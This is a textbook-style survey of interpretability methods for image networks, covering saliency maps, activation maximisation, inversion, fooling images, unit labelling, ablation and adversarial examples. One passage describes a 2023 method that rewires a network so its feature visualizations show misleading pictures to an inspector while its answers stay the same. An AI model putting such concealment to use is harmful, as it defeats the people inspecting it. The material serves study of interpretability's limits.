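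Some researchers now use saliency maps to change networks as well as inspect them. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses them as part of the reward when training a model that answers questions about images. To check the effect, it added noise to either the main objects or the background. Compared with the original model, the trained model lost more accuracy when the noise was on the objects and less when it was on the background. Like the grey square, this check changes the image and measures the answer, so it does not require trusting the maps.

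## Making images that excite a unit or a class

Activation maximisation searches for an image that excites a chosen unit, whereas saliency maps and deconvnet reconstructions describe how a network responded to one photograph. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and tried it on small networks, three years before AlexNet.

Researchers could instead have collected the real images that activate a unit most strongly. But someone then has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, and only part of each image may matter. Searching for an image that excites the unit can go beyond the images in a collection.

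### Climbing the gradient

Erhan and colleagues looked for the input x that gives the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed size:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's total before the non-linear function. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is the average norm of the training images. Without this limit on the norm, the search could keep raising many units' totals by increasing the image's contrast.

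The search starts from random pixels and takes small steps along the gradient, rescaling the image to norm ρ after each one. It ends when the activation stops rising.

For unit A, the total is 2 × left − 2 × right − 0.5, so the gradient is always (2, −2). Suppose ρ is 1 and the search starts at (0.6, 0.8), where the total is −0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the pair becomes (0.8, 0.6), which still has norm 1 and gives a total of −0.1. The next step gives (1.0, 0.4), which rescaling shrinks to (0.93, 0.37), with a total of 0.61. The search ends at (0.71, −0.71), the same pattern as the weights. If the search had used the activation after the rectifier, it would have stayed at the starting point, because both the activation and its gradient are zero there.

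Images made to excite a unit can contain values that no real pixel has, such as a brightness of −0.71. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the values for handwritten digits between 0 and 1, but the results were worse. Their pictures therefore show which pixels to brighten or darken, and may not be images that the network could receive.

They tested two kinds of three-layer network on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. Some patterns in the higher layers looked like corners or rough digits. When they fed the patterns back into the network, each mostly excited the unit it was made for. But with 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starting points no longer led to the same result. They suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller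 images were so simple. AlexNet's images have about 130 times as many pixels as the larger patches.

### Images of a whole class

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a network similar to AlexNet in 2013, a year after Le and colleagues had used it on a unit that detected faces. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty:

I* = arg max S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

S_c(I) is the score of class c for image I, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training image because that average was subtracted from every image before the network processed it. Negative values therefore meant darker than average.

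For unit A with λ = 4, the gradient of the penalised total is 2 − 8 × left for the left pixel and −2 − 8 × right for the right one. With a step size of 0.1, the search goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, −0.2), then to (0.24, −0.24), and settles at (0.25, −0.25). Adding back an average brightness of 0.5 gives 0.75 and 0.25, both possible pixel values. Without the penalty, each step would change both pixels by another 0.2.

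Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the probability that the network calculates from all the scores. The probability can rise even when the image contains no more evidence for the class. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, for example, the first has a probability of 73 per cent, and lowering the second score to −3 raises this to 99.3 per cent. When the researchers tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less clear.

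Each of their class images combined several aspects of the class. They published pictures for only a few classes and did not test whether people could recognise them. The penalty also reflects a very weak assumption about what images look like, because it is the same for a given amount of contrast whether that contrast forms a dog or scattered dots.

### Recovering an image from its representation

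A similar search can show what a whole layer has kept of a photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from noise and searched for an image whose representation in one layer matched the photograph's.

In the two-pixel network, the layer of units A and B has the same representation, (0.9, 0), for the pair 0.9 and 0.2, the pair 0.8 and 0.1, and every other pair whose left pixel is brighter by 0.7. The layer keeps the difference between the pixels but discards their overall brightness. Inversion can return any of these pairs, and comparing them shows what information the layer discards.

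Mahendran and Vedaldi minimised

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + penalties

where Φ₀ is the representation to match and Φ(x) is that of the candidate image. One penalty kept pixel values within a normal range. The other, called total variation, added up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth areas. In the two-pixel example, a penalty on distance from mid-grey would select 0.85 and 0.15, so the brightness of the result would come from the penalty and not from the network.

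They inverted every stage of a near-copy of AlexNet for 100 photographs. The error below is the distance between the reconstruction's representation and the original's, as a percentage of the average distance between the representations of two different photographs.

| Layer | Error | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0 | Almost the original photograph |
| Last convolutional | 25.7 | Still faithful to the photograph, but fuzzier |
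| First fully connected | 18.6 | Similar parts, not identical to the original ones |
| Class scores | 8.5 | A rough sketch with some recognisable elements |

Images reconstructed from the class scores have the lowest error but resemble the original least, because the error compares the representations rather than the images. A flamingo reconstructed from the last layers appeared as several flamingos or parts of flamingos, at different positions and sizes. The network's representations of these pictures were nearly the same as its representation of the original photograph.

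AlexNet has two halves that stay separate in the early layers. Reconstructions from each half showed that one had specialised in broad areas of colour and the other in fine differences of brightness, although nobody had designed them to.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first network's representations. It recovered colours and rough contours even from the final class probabilities. Some of this detail may have come from the second network, which could learn, for example, that flamingos are usually pink.

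Inversion shows what information is still present in a layer, but not whether later layers use it. The resulting pictures also depend heavily on the penalties. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made these much weaker, the representations still matched very closely, but the pictures hardly resembled natural images.

### Confident answers to meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune hoped to produce recognisable images of the classes that a near-copy of AlexNet was trained to identify (*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, 2014). People could not recognise many of the resulting images, but the network classified them with almost complete certainty.

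Their main method was an evolutionary algorithm that did not use gradients. It kept the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked one of these images, changed it at random, and gave the new version to the network. If the new image got a higher confidence score for any class than that class's current best, it replaced that image.

They tried two ways of storing the images. One recorded every pixel separately and started from noise. The other used a small formula, built from functions such as sine waves, to calculate each pixel's colour from its position. One change to the formula could alter the whole picture, so this method tended to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. They also tested a network that recognised handwritten digits.

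| Network | How images were stored | Rounds of evolution | Median confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99 |
| Digits | Formula | 200 | 99.99 |
| Photographs | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59 |
| Photographs | Formula | 5,000 | 88.11 |

For comparison, the network's median confidence was 86.7 per cent for real photographs that it classified correctly. High confidence therefore did not show that an image was meaningful. People had used similar formulas to produce recognisable pictures, so the drawing method was not the reason these images were meaningless.

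Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. However, Nguyen and colleagues maximised the class probability, which Simonyan's group had deliberately avoided doing. When Nguyen's group added a penalty like Simonyan's, the images became more recognisable, and the average confidence was still 98.6 per cent.

The images had some features of the classes they were made for. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many repeated the same element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network relied on small details more than on the overall structure of objects. A second network with the same design, trained from a different random start, gave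 the same first answer for about 64 per cent of the images, so the images contained features that such networks generally use.

Their main explanation was that a classifier divides all possible images among its classes, including those unlike any photograph. The region it assigns to "starfish" may be far larger than the region real photographs of starfish occupy, and nothing keeps a search for the highest score near those photographs. This undermines activation maximisation as evidence, since an image can excite a unit strongly without resembling anything the unit responds to in normal use. Adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to a photograph alters the network's classification, point to a related weakness.

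Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a class for fooling images and retraining. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help for digits. For photographs, the median confidence for new fooling images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network put 45 of 70 recognisable formula-drawn pictures in the new class, so it may have learned to detect the style of drawing rather than whether an image was meaningless.

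### Adding assumptions about natural images

Six months later, the same three researchers and two colleagues argued that earlier searches had failed because their assumptions about images were too weak. Yosinski and colleagues changed the ascent step to

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

where a is the activation, η is the step size, and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more natural after each step. They combined four such operations:

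- Decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1, which prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating.
- Blurring smooths out fine patterns.
- Clipping by size sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero, which leaves areas blank if the unit does not need them.
- Clipping by contribution sets pixels to zero if they hardly affect the activation. It estimates the contribution as the pixel's value times its gradient.

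Clipping by size and clipping by contribution can remove different pixels. A pixel with a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.02 has an estimated contribution of 0.01, while one with a value of 0.1 and a gradient of 3 has an estimated contribution of 0.3. Clipping by size would remove the second pixel first, although its estimated contribution is larger.

Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four that produced recognisable pictures in different styles. They could nearly always guess a class from a set of its pictures. They had chosen the settings because the pictures looked good, so being recognisable does not by itself prove that the pictures were faithful to the network. But none of the four operations contains any information about gorillas, so if a gorilla appears, its shape must come from the network's weights. Some pictures of beetles had coherent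 structure across more than 100 pixels, which suggests that the network had learned something about the layout of whole objects, and not just small details.

The group also offered a tentative hypothesis for why searches without such operations fill images with fine patterns. In the first layer, units that detect coarse edges had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for those that detect fine edges. A second-layer unit that uses both may therefore need much larger weights for the fine edges. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would change fine patterns more than coarse ones.

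Synthetic pictures could also reveal features that were absent from the real images that excited a unit most. The nine real images that most excited one unit in the fifth layer all showed dogs' faces. The synthetic pictures for that unit also contained hints of flowers, and the unit did respond to flowers on a blanket in another image.

### Dumbbells with arms attached

In *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post from the same month, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with noise and gradually changed it until a network would classify it as a banana. This did not work well until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in natural images.

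Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested using such pictures to check whether a network had learned the right features. One network's pictures of dumbbells always included a muscular arm, and they thought the network might never have seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. This resembles Pomerleau's discovery that his driving network followed the grass, and it suggests adding photographs of dumbbells on the floor to the training set. The pictures show that arms raise the network's score for dumbbells, but not that the network needs an arm to recognise a dumbbell. Pomerleau checked his explanation against test images, but Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report whether their network failed to recognise dumbbells without arms.

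The post also described a search that did not target a particular class. It started with a photograph and changed it to strengthen whatever a chosen layer had already detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each step made it look more like one, until a detailed bird appeared. Lower layers added strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers added whole objects, which gives a rough idea of how complex each layer's features are. Which objects appear depends on the starting photograph and the training images. One network produced animals in the clouds because it was trained mostly on pictures of animals.

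### Choosing how much to assume

By 2017 researchers had tried many more ways of making the pictures look natural. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) arranged these methods by the strength of the assumptions each one made.

| Assumption | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | The search may change any pixel | Noise and fine patterns dominate |
| Few fine patterns | Blur the image or penalise differences between neighbours | Real edges also become weaker |
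| Robustness | Shift, turn or resize the image slightly before each step | The image can still look unlike a photograph |
| Learned model of photographs | Search only among images that the model considers likely | The model may supply details that the network does not use |
| Real photographs only | Pick the strongest examples from a collection | Things that merely occur together look equally important |

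The last two rows show why a more realistic picture is not necessarily better evidence. If a unit responds only to a dog's fur, a model trained on photographs may add the rest of the dog. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that such a model may make it unclear which parts of a picture come from the network being studied.

"Feature Visualization" (2017) mainly uses robustness to small changes in the image, along with a method that makes fine patterns grow more slowly. It leaves open whether this method only speeds up the search or also acts as another assumption about how the image should look. It attributes fine patterns partly to the network's design, because pooling steps and filters that skip positions create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

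One picture may also show only part of what a unit responds to. Unit C in the two-pixel network responds to contrast on either side, but a search that starts with the left pixel clearly brighter will only make the left pixel brighter still. Olah and colleagues therefore made several pictures at once, using a search that favoured differences between them. For one unit, a single picture had seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responded to fur. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. But favouring differences can also add irrelevant details.

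The images for some units showed an odd mixture, such as cats, foxes and cars, which raised doubts about studying units individually. Olah and colleagues considered the method one of the most promising available, but wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to alter a network so that its pictures are misleading but its answers to photographs stay the same.

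Their first method relies on the fact that the images in a search, from the initial noise to the finished picture, look quite unlike photographs. They trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for search images. Suppose the network has a unit F for feathers and a unit D for doughnuts. The altered unit then adds two rectified values:

max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number, such as 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8 and D = 0, E is 1, so the first term is 0 and the second is 8. The unit responds to feathers as before. During a search E is 0, so the second term disappears and the search sees only D. The resulting picture shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every class in an image network and its accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They could also make the units show the Mona Lisa.

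The other method added units that stayed at zero for all natural images. Synthetic pictures usually excite units far more than photographs do, so they could activate the added units, which then controlled the result of the search. The search produced almost the same picture for all 512 units in one layer, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both methods require access to the network's weights. A company could in principle use them to hide something from an outside inspector, but they do not show that ordinary networks are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unaltered network, comparing the activations that class pictures and photographs produced in each layer. On their scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers,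 and their scores rose only in the last third.

In the middle layers, a picture made for "cat" was no closer to photographs of cats than to photographs of pizza. Some difference between made pictures and photographs is expected, because a good picture for "airplane" might leave out the sky that appears in most photographs of airplanes, but this hardly explains the result for "cat". The test covered only the class units of one network and one way of making the pictures, so other methods might do better.

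Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing only the images that give a unit its highest and lowest values, and those values, does not guarantee useful predictions for other images. For example, with pixels between 0 and 1, unit A's total is highest at 1.5 for the pair (1, 0) and lowest at −2.5 for (0, 1). A unit with weights 3.9 and −0.1 and a bias of −2.4 has the same highest and lowest totals for the same pairs, so these images can't distinguish the two units. But for two white pixels, unit A has a total of −0.5 and is off, while the other unit has a total of 1.4, almost its maximum.

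The theorem covers neural networks in general and even much simpler functions. It is about guarantees, so the pictures may still be informative about most units in practice. Additional evidence also helps, and in this example a single white pair would distinguish the units. Geirhos and colleagues recommended using such pictures to suggest ideas, not confirm them, and always together with other methods. They warned that someone could manipulate the strongest real examples too.

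### Measuring whether the pictures help

The basic method has changed little. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses the objective and ascent step from 2009, but its basic formula leaves out the fixed norm. Researchers have recently paid more attention to whether people learn anything from the pictures.

*VITAL* (2025) tested a new way of making these images on 58 people. In the hardest task, participants described a picture in a word or short phrase without knowing what it was supposed to show. The median similarity score for their descriptions was more than 0.2 higher with the new method than with the alternatives. This is better evidence than a researcher's own impression, but it measures how well people can name what is in a picture, so the doughnut image made by the altered feather unit would also score well.

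Asking people to predict a unit's behaviour is a more direct test. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which 191 participants saw pictures made for a unit and two versions of a photograph. Each version had a patch covering a different part, with one patch placed to make the unit's activation as low as possible and the other to keep it as high as possible. Knowing roughly what kind of object the unit responds to is less useful here, since both versions show the same scene.

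Tests that compare different photographs can be too easy. In a common test discussed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people see images that excite a unit strongly and others that excite it weakly, then choose which of two new images the unit responds to. In one example, the weak images made it obvious that the unit did not detect corn, so participants could rule out the wrong answer without knowing what the unit did detect. As a control, the paper replaced the strong images with uninformative ones. If the test measures understanding of the unit, people should then do no better than chance.

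*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied the method to networks that generate images. It relied on visual judgement because there was still no accepted measure of how well people can interpret such pictures. It showed each synthetic picture beside real examples and beside images that the network generated when researchers artificially strengthened the feature to test the feature's effect on the output.

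## Detectors that appeared without labels

Units that respond to dogs are unsurprising in a network trained to label dogs. But two experiments from this period found units that responded to things that had not been labeled in training, which suggested that networks form some of the same concepts as people without being taught them.

### Faces in ten million video frames

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network without labels on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They wanted to find out whether a unit would learn to respond to faces simply because faces were common. Earlier networks trained without labels had mostly learned to detect edges and blobs, and Le and colleagues suspected that those networks had been too small.

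Their own network had nine layers and 1 billion weights, about 16 times as many as AlexNet. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, so the image itself serves as the correct answer. It had three stages, and each was trained to minimise

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

where x is the stage's input. The weights W₁ turn x into activations, W₂ turns these back into a copy of x, and the first term measures the error in the copy. In the second term, each pooling unit j squares a group of neighbouring activations, adds them up and takes the square root (ε is a tiny constant). This term penalises having many groups active at once. If two filters give 3 and 4 for the same image, they cost √(9 + 16) = 5 in one group but 3 + 4 = 7 in separate groups. Training therefore tends to put filters that are active together in the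 same group, and the pooling unit then responds to several versions of a pattern.

Finding a face unit did require labels. Le and colleagues collected 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, treated any image above the threshold as a face, and kept the best result.

| How the images were classified | Accuracy (%) |
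|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8 |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0 |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0 |
| Best unit after training without the frames that contained faces | 72.5 |
| Best of 100,000 patches of training images, used as templates | 74.0 |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7 |

The best unit made about half as many errors as guessing, but still got nearly 6,800 images wrong. Its score is slightly inflated, because Le and colleagues chose the unit and the threshold on the same images they used to measure accuracy. This selection can't explain the whole result, since the same kind of selection gave only 67.0 per cent in the untrained network. The drop to 72.5 per cent without faces in the training frames suggests that the unit's response came from the faces in the videos.

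It is less certain that the unit responded to faces themselves. The faces came from one collection of photographs and the other images from another, so any difference between the collections could have helped the unit tell them apart. However, the unit still responded when Le and colleagues moved, resized and turned ten faces. The artificial image that activated the unit most also looked like a face.

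Using the same procedure, Le and colleagues found a unit that detected cats' faces with about 75 per cent accuracy and one that detected human bodies with about 77 per cent, where guessing again gave 64.8 per cent. They had chosen these concepts because both are common on YouTube, so the results reveal little about how many of the network's units respond to anything people could name.

### Beds and lamps in a network trained on scenes

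Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, asked people to name what the units in whole layers responded to. They trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels did not include objects. The network classified the scene correctly in 50.0 per cent of new photographs.

The researchers studied scenes rather than single objects because an object's parts are hard to define. A network might recognise faces by parts that have no names, but the parts of a bedroom are mostly objects such as beds and lamps, which people would recognise if the network represented them.

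Zhou and colleagues first checked whether objects affected how the network classified scenes. They took photographs in which people had outlined every object and removed the objects one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least reduced the correct scene's score, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87 per cent of bedrooms, but a wall in only 28 per cent. Bookcases remained in 96 per cent of bookstores.

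This test identifies the objects that the network needed, but not whether any unit stood for them. To study the units, Zhou and colleagues had to find out which part of an image each one responded to:

1. They ran 200,000 images through the network, about half of scenes and half of objects, and picked the ones that activated the unit most.
2. They covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 overlapping positions in each image and recorded how much the unit's activation changed.
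3. They lined up the resulting maps on the place where the unit had been most active and averaged them.

Zeiler and Fergus had slid a grey square over photographs in a similar way, but Zhou and colleagues combined many images to estimate one region for each unit. These regions were much smaller than the network's wiring allowed. A unit in the fifth convolutional layer could respond to an area 195 pixels across, but the area that affected it averaged 72 pixels across, which is about 14 per cent of the possible area.

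Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, then looked at these regions in the 60 images that activated a unit most. They named what the images had in common, marked the exceptions, and put the concept into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. To catch careless workers, Zhou and colleagues mixed in three images with strongly negative scores for the unit. Workers had to mark these as exceptions before they could submit.

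A unit's precision was the share of its images that fitted the label. A unit labelled "lamps" had a precision of 83 per cent if 50 of its 60 images showed lamps. Zhou and colleagues compared the layers using only units with a precision above 75 per cent, about 60 per cent of the units in each layer.

In the first two layers, many units responded to simple elements and colours. Units that responded to objects and scenes were more common in the fourth and fifth layers. In the fifth, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, so 141 (55 per cent) did. *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of slides by Zhou, gives a count of 151, and only 59 for a network of the same design trained to name objects. Both counts for the scene network are close to the total number of units expected to pass the 75 per cent bar. Some of the units that passed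 detected scenes or parts of objects, so the counts of object detectors probably include some units below the bar.

The network trained on scenes, without object labels, had more than twice as many object detectors as the network trained on objects, perhaps because objects help to tell scenes apart. The network trained on objects had more units for parts, such as the bodies and legs of dogs, which help to tell one object from another.

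Usefulness also seems to explain which objects the scene network's units detected. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a particular type of lamp. The number of units that detected an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how common the object was in scenes, and of 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a scene.

For *Network Dissection*, a paper mainly about labelling units automatically, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had new raters check the 2014 labels against each unit's top 15 images. The table shows how many labels the raters accepted and the size of the regions that Zhou and colleagues had measured. The labels include colours and textures as well as objects.

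| Convolutional layer | Width a unit could respond to (pixels) | Width that affected it (pixels) | Units whose label raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 18 | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 2 | 67 | 37 | 126 of 256 (49%) |
| 3 | 99 | 52 | 247 of 384 (64%) |
| 4 | 131 | 60 | 258 of 384 (67%) |
| 5 | 195 | 72 | 194 of 256 (76%) |

People who had not written the labels mostly agreed with them, especially in the highest layer. But they too saw only the images that activated each unit most.

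### What the top images leave out

Like Zeiler and Fergus's nine patches, the 60 images are extreme cases. Even if they all show lamps, the unit might stay inactive for most other lamps. Zhou and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the units on 8,220 other photographs with outlined objects and counting missed objects against a unit. They reported that many units located their objects well.

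A later test was less favourable. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) recorded the activations of units in an AlexNet trained to classify objects, using all 721,536 training photographs that it classified correctly. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 photographs showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 98 per cent. But those 59 were among 1,241 photographs of monarchs in the collection, 72 of which did not activate the unit at all.

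A lower threshold would catch more monarchs but also let in other images. At the threshold that best balanced the two, the share of monarchs above it was 82 percentage points higher than the share of other images, a strong preference for monarchs. But other images outnumbered monarchs by about 580 to 1, so roughly 99 per cent of the images above the threshold showed something else.

Gale and colleagues concluded that such units are not object detectors, although they admitted that this depends on how strictly one defines the term. They suggested that the butterfly unit responds to an unknown feature more common in monarchs than in other classes. Such a unit can still be useful, because later layers combine its output with that of many others.

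Researchers also tested whether people could name units from artificial images. Participants looked at 100 images made to excite each unit and answered whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of participants said yes for only 4.3 per cent of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, compared with 59.3 per cent of the output units. Names that participants agreed on could still be misleading. They named one unit's images "dogs", but computer monitors activated that unit most on average.

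The top images also account for very little of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit in a later image network, ResNet-50, to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, a unit's top 15 photographs, the same fraction as 60 out of 200,000, accounted for only 0.258 per cent of its total effect. Each mattered more than eight times as much as an average photograph, but 15 were too few to add up to much. The top 10 per cent accounted for 31 per cent of the effect, and the top half for 77 per cent.

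The top images are a good guide to a unit that responds to the same thing at every level of activation. One unit that Oikarinen and Weng describe came close to this, responding to different types of birds at different levels. Another responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs and similar animals, so someone who saw only its top images would have called it a snow detector. Such a unit is polysemantic: it responds to several unrelated things.

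*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents another automatic labelling method, found a similar problem even in the units that were easiest to interpret. Their labels fitted images from the top 0.1 per cent well, but many images from the top 1 and 5 per cent showed quite different things. Labels for colours fitted these wider ranges better than labels for objects did, partly because the collection had few images of each object. If the top 5 per cent contained more images than there were images of lamps, even a perfect lamp detector would have some images without lamps in that range.

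A unit's apparent meaning can change completely depending on which collection the examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated units in the language model BERT. One unit's top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels were about people taking things out of bags and pockets.

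To find out how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a unit, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets. The patterns were therefore real, but units had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections. Random directions produced patterns about as often as single units did.

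Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how sentences are arranged in BERT's representation. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other and have something in common, but they will be a different group in each collection. The scene network's 200,000 images came from two collections, which somewhat reduces the risk of a label that fits only one collection, but Zhou and colleagues did not check whether each collection alone would have produced the same labels.

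A label can also be wrong about which part of the image matters. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, give an example in which the photographs that excite one unit most all show dogs' heads. The unit might detect heads, only snouts, or a type of fur found only on heads. An image made to excite the unit combined a snout, eyes and fur in the right arrangement, which supported the label "head". For the scene network, covering patches of an image had already narrowed down the relevant area, but an area that contains a lamp also contains its colour and outline, so this method could not show which of them a unit detected.

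### Whether the network uses its detectors

Morcos and colleagues removed units from networks to see how much the networks depend on them. Removing units that respond mainly to one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing others. They questioned how important such units are and warned that studying them might be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result but showed that removing a unit can sharply lower accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points. Removing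 a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. This somewhat exaggerates the units' importance, because with 365 classes and 200 test images for each, which class is worst affected depends partly on chance. The examples are more convincing, because the worst-affected classes matched what appeared in the images that activated each unit most strongly. Removing the ten units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

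These results support the 2014 interpretation, since the scene network relies on some of its object detectors. They are also compatible with Gale and colleagues' findings, because a unit that misses most butterflies can still help the network recognise some of them. Olah gives a similar example from another image network, where removing a unit that responded to right-facing animal heads caused the network to misclassify right-facing animals. Nobody has comparable evidence for the 2012 face unit, because Le and colleagues did not remove it to see whether the network reproduced faces less well.

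The evidence from language models is weaker. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of units in another language model. If a description is right, changing the units it picks out should change the model's behaviour in the expected way. On most tasks, changing these units had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones. The only exception was units related to numbers. Choosing units by how closely their activations followed the relevant pattern worked much better, but the effect still depended on hundreds of units together. The paper found no task where changing a single unit altered the model's behaviour.

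## Whether single units or directions carry meaning

If a model's behaviour depends on hundreds of units together, labelling them one at a time may be a mistake. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised this objection in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), a year before the scene network's object detectors were published. They reported that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as single units. They also found that changes to an image too small to see could make a network misclassify it.

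### Random directions that look meaningful

To find out what unit i responds to, researchers usually looked at the images that activate it most:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, for x in I

Here φ(x) is the layer's representation of image x, and I is a set of images that the network did not train on. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Since eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, the result is simply the activation of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction, v:

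x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, for x in I

Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions, or mixtures of units, picked out images that seemed related, as single units did. In a network that recognised digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The top photographs for random directions in AlexNet also seemed to belong together. If training reserved each unit for one feature, one might expect a random direction to pick out unrelated images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

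The top images for a random direction have something in common, just as those for a single unit do. This undermines the common argument that a unit must stand for something because its top images have something in common. It doesn't mean that every direction describes the network equally well. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at the top of each ranking.

Such a ranking can miss part of what a direction responds to, as the two-pixel network shows. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), so the direction's value is 0.6 times the activation of unit A plus 0.8 times that of unit B. A black pixel to the left of a white one gives 0 for A and 1.5 for B, so the direction gives 1.2. The reverse pair gives 0.9. The strongest pairs for this direction therefore all have a brighter right pixel, like the strongest pairs for unit B. But the direction also responds to the opposite pattern,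 three-quarters as strongly, while B gives 0.

### Small changes that alter the answer

For their second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

where f is the network's answer. This is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised

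c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

instead. The loss is the error the network would have if l were the correct label, and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They searched for a value of c that gave a small change but still produced the label l. They called the resulting images adversarial examples.

Suppose a classifier outputs "left brighter" when unit A's activation is above 0.5. A left pixel of 0.9 and a right pixel of 0.2 give an activation of 0.9. The smallest change that lowers it to 0.5 darkens the left pixel by 0.1 and brightens the right one by 0.1, which would be visible. But if a unit had 10,000 input pixels and weights of the same size, changing each pixel by only 0.00002, in whichever direction lowers the unit's total, would also lower it by 0.4. Random changes of that size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.004.

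Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, in every network, including AlexNet and a car classifier built on the network that had learned from YouTube frames. They altered a series of photographs so that AlexNet labeled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images, measured as the square root of the average squared change per pixel, was 0.0065. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

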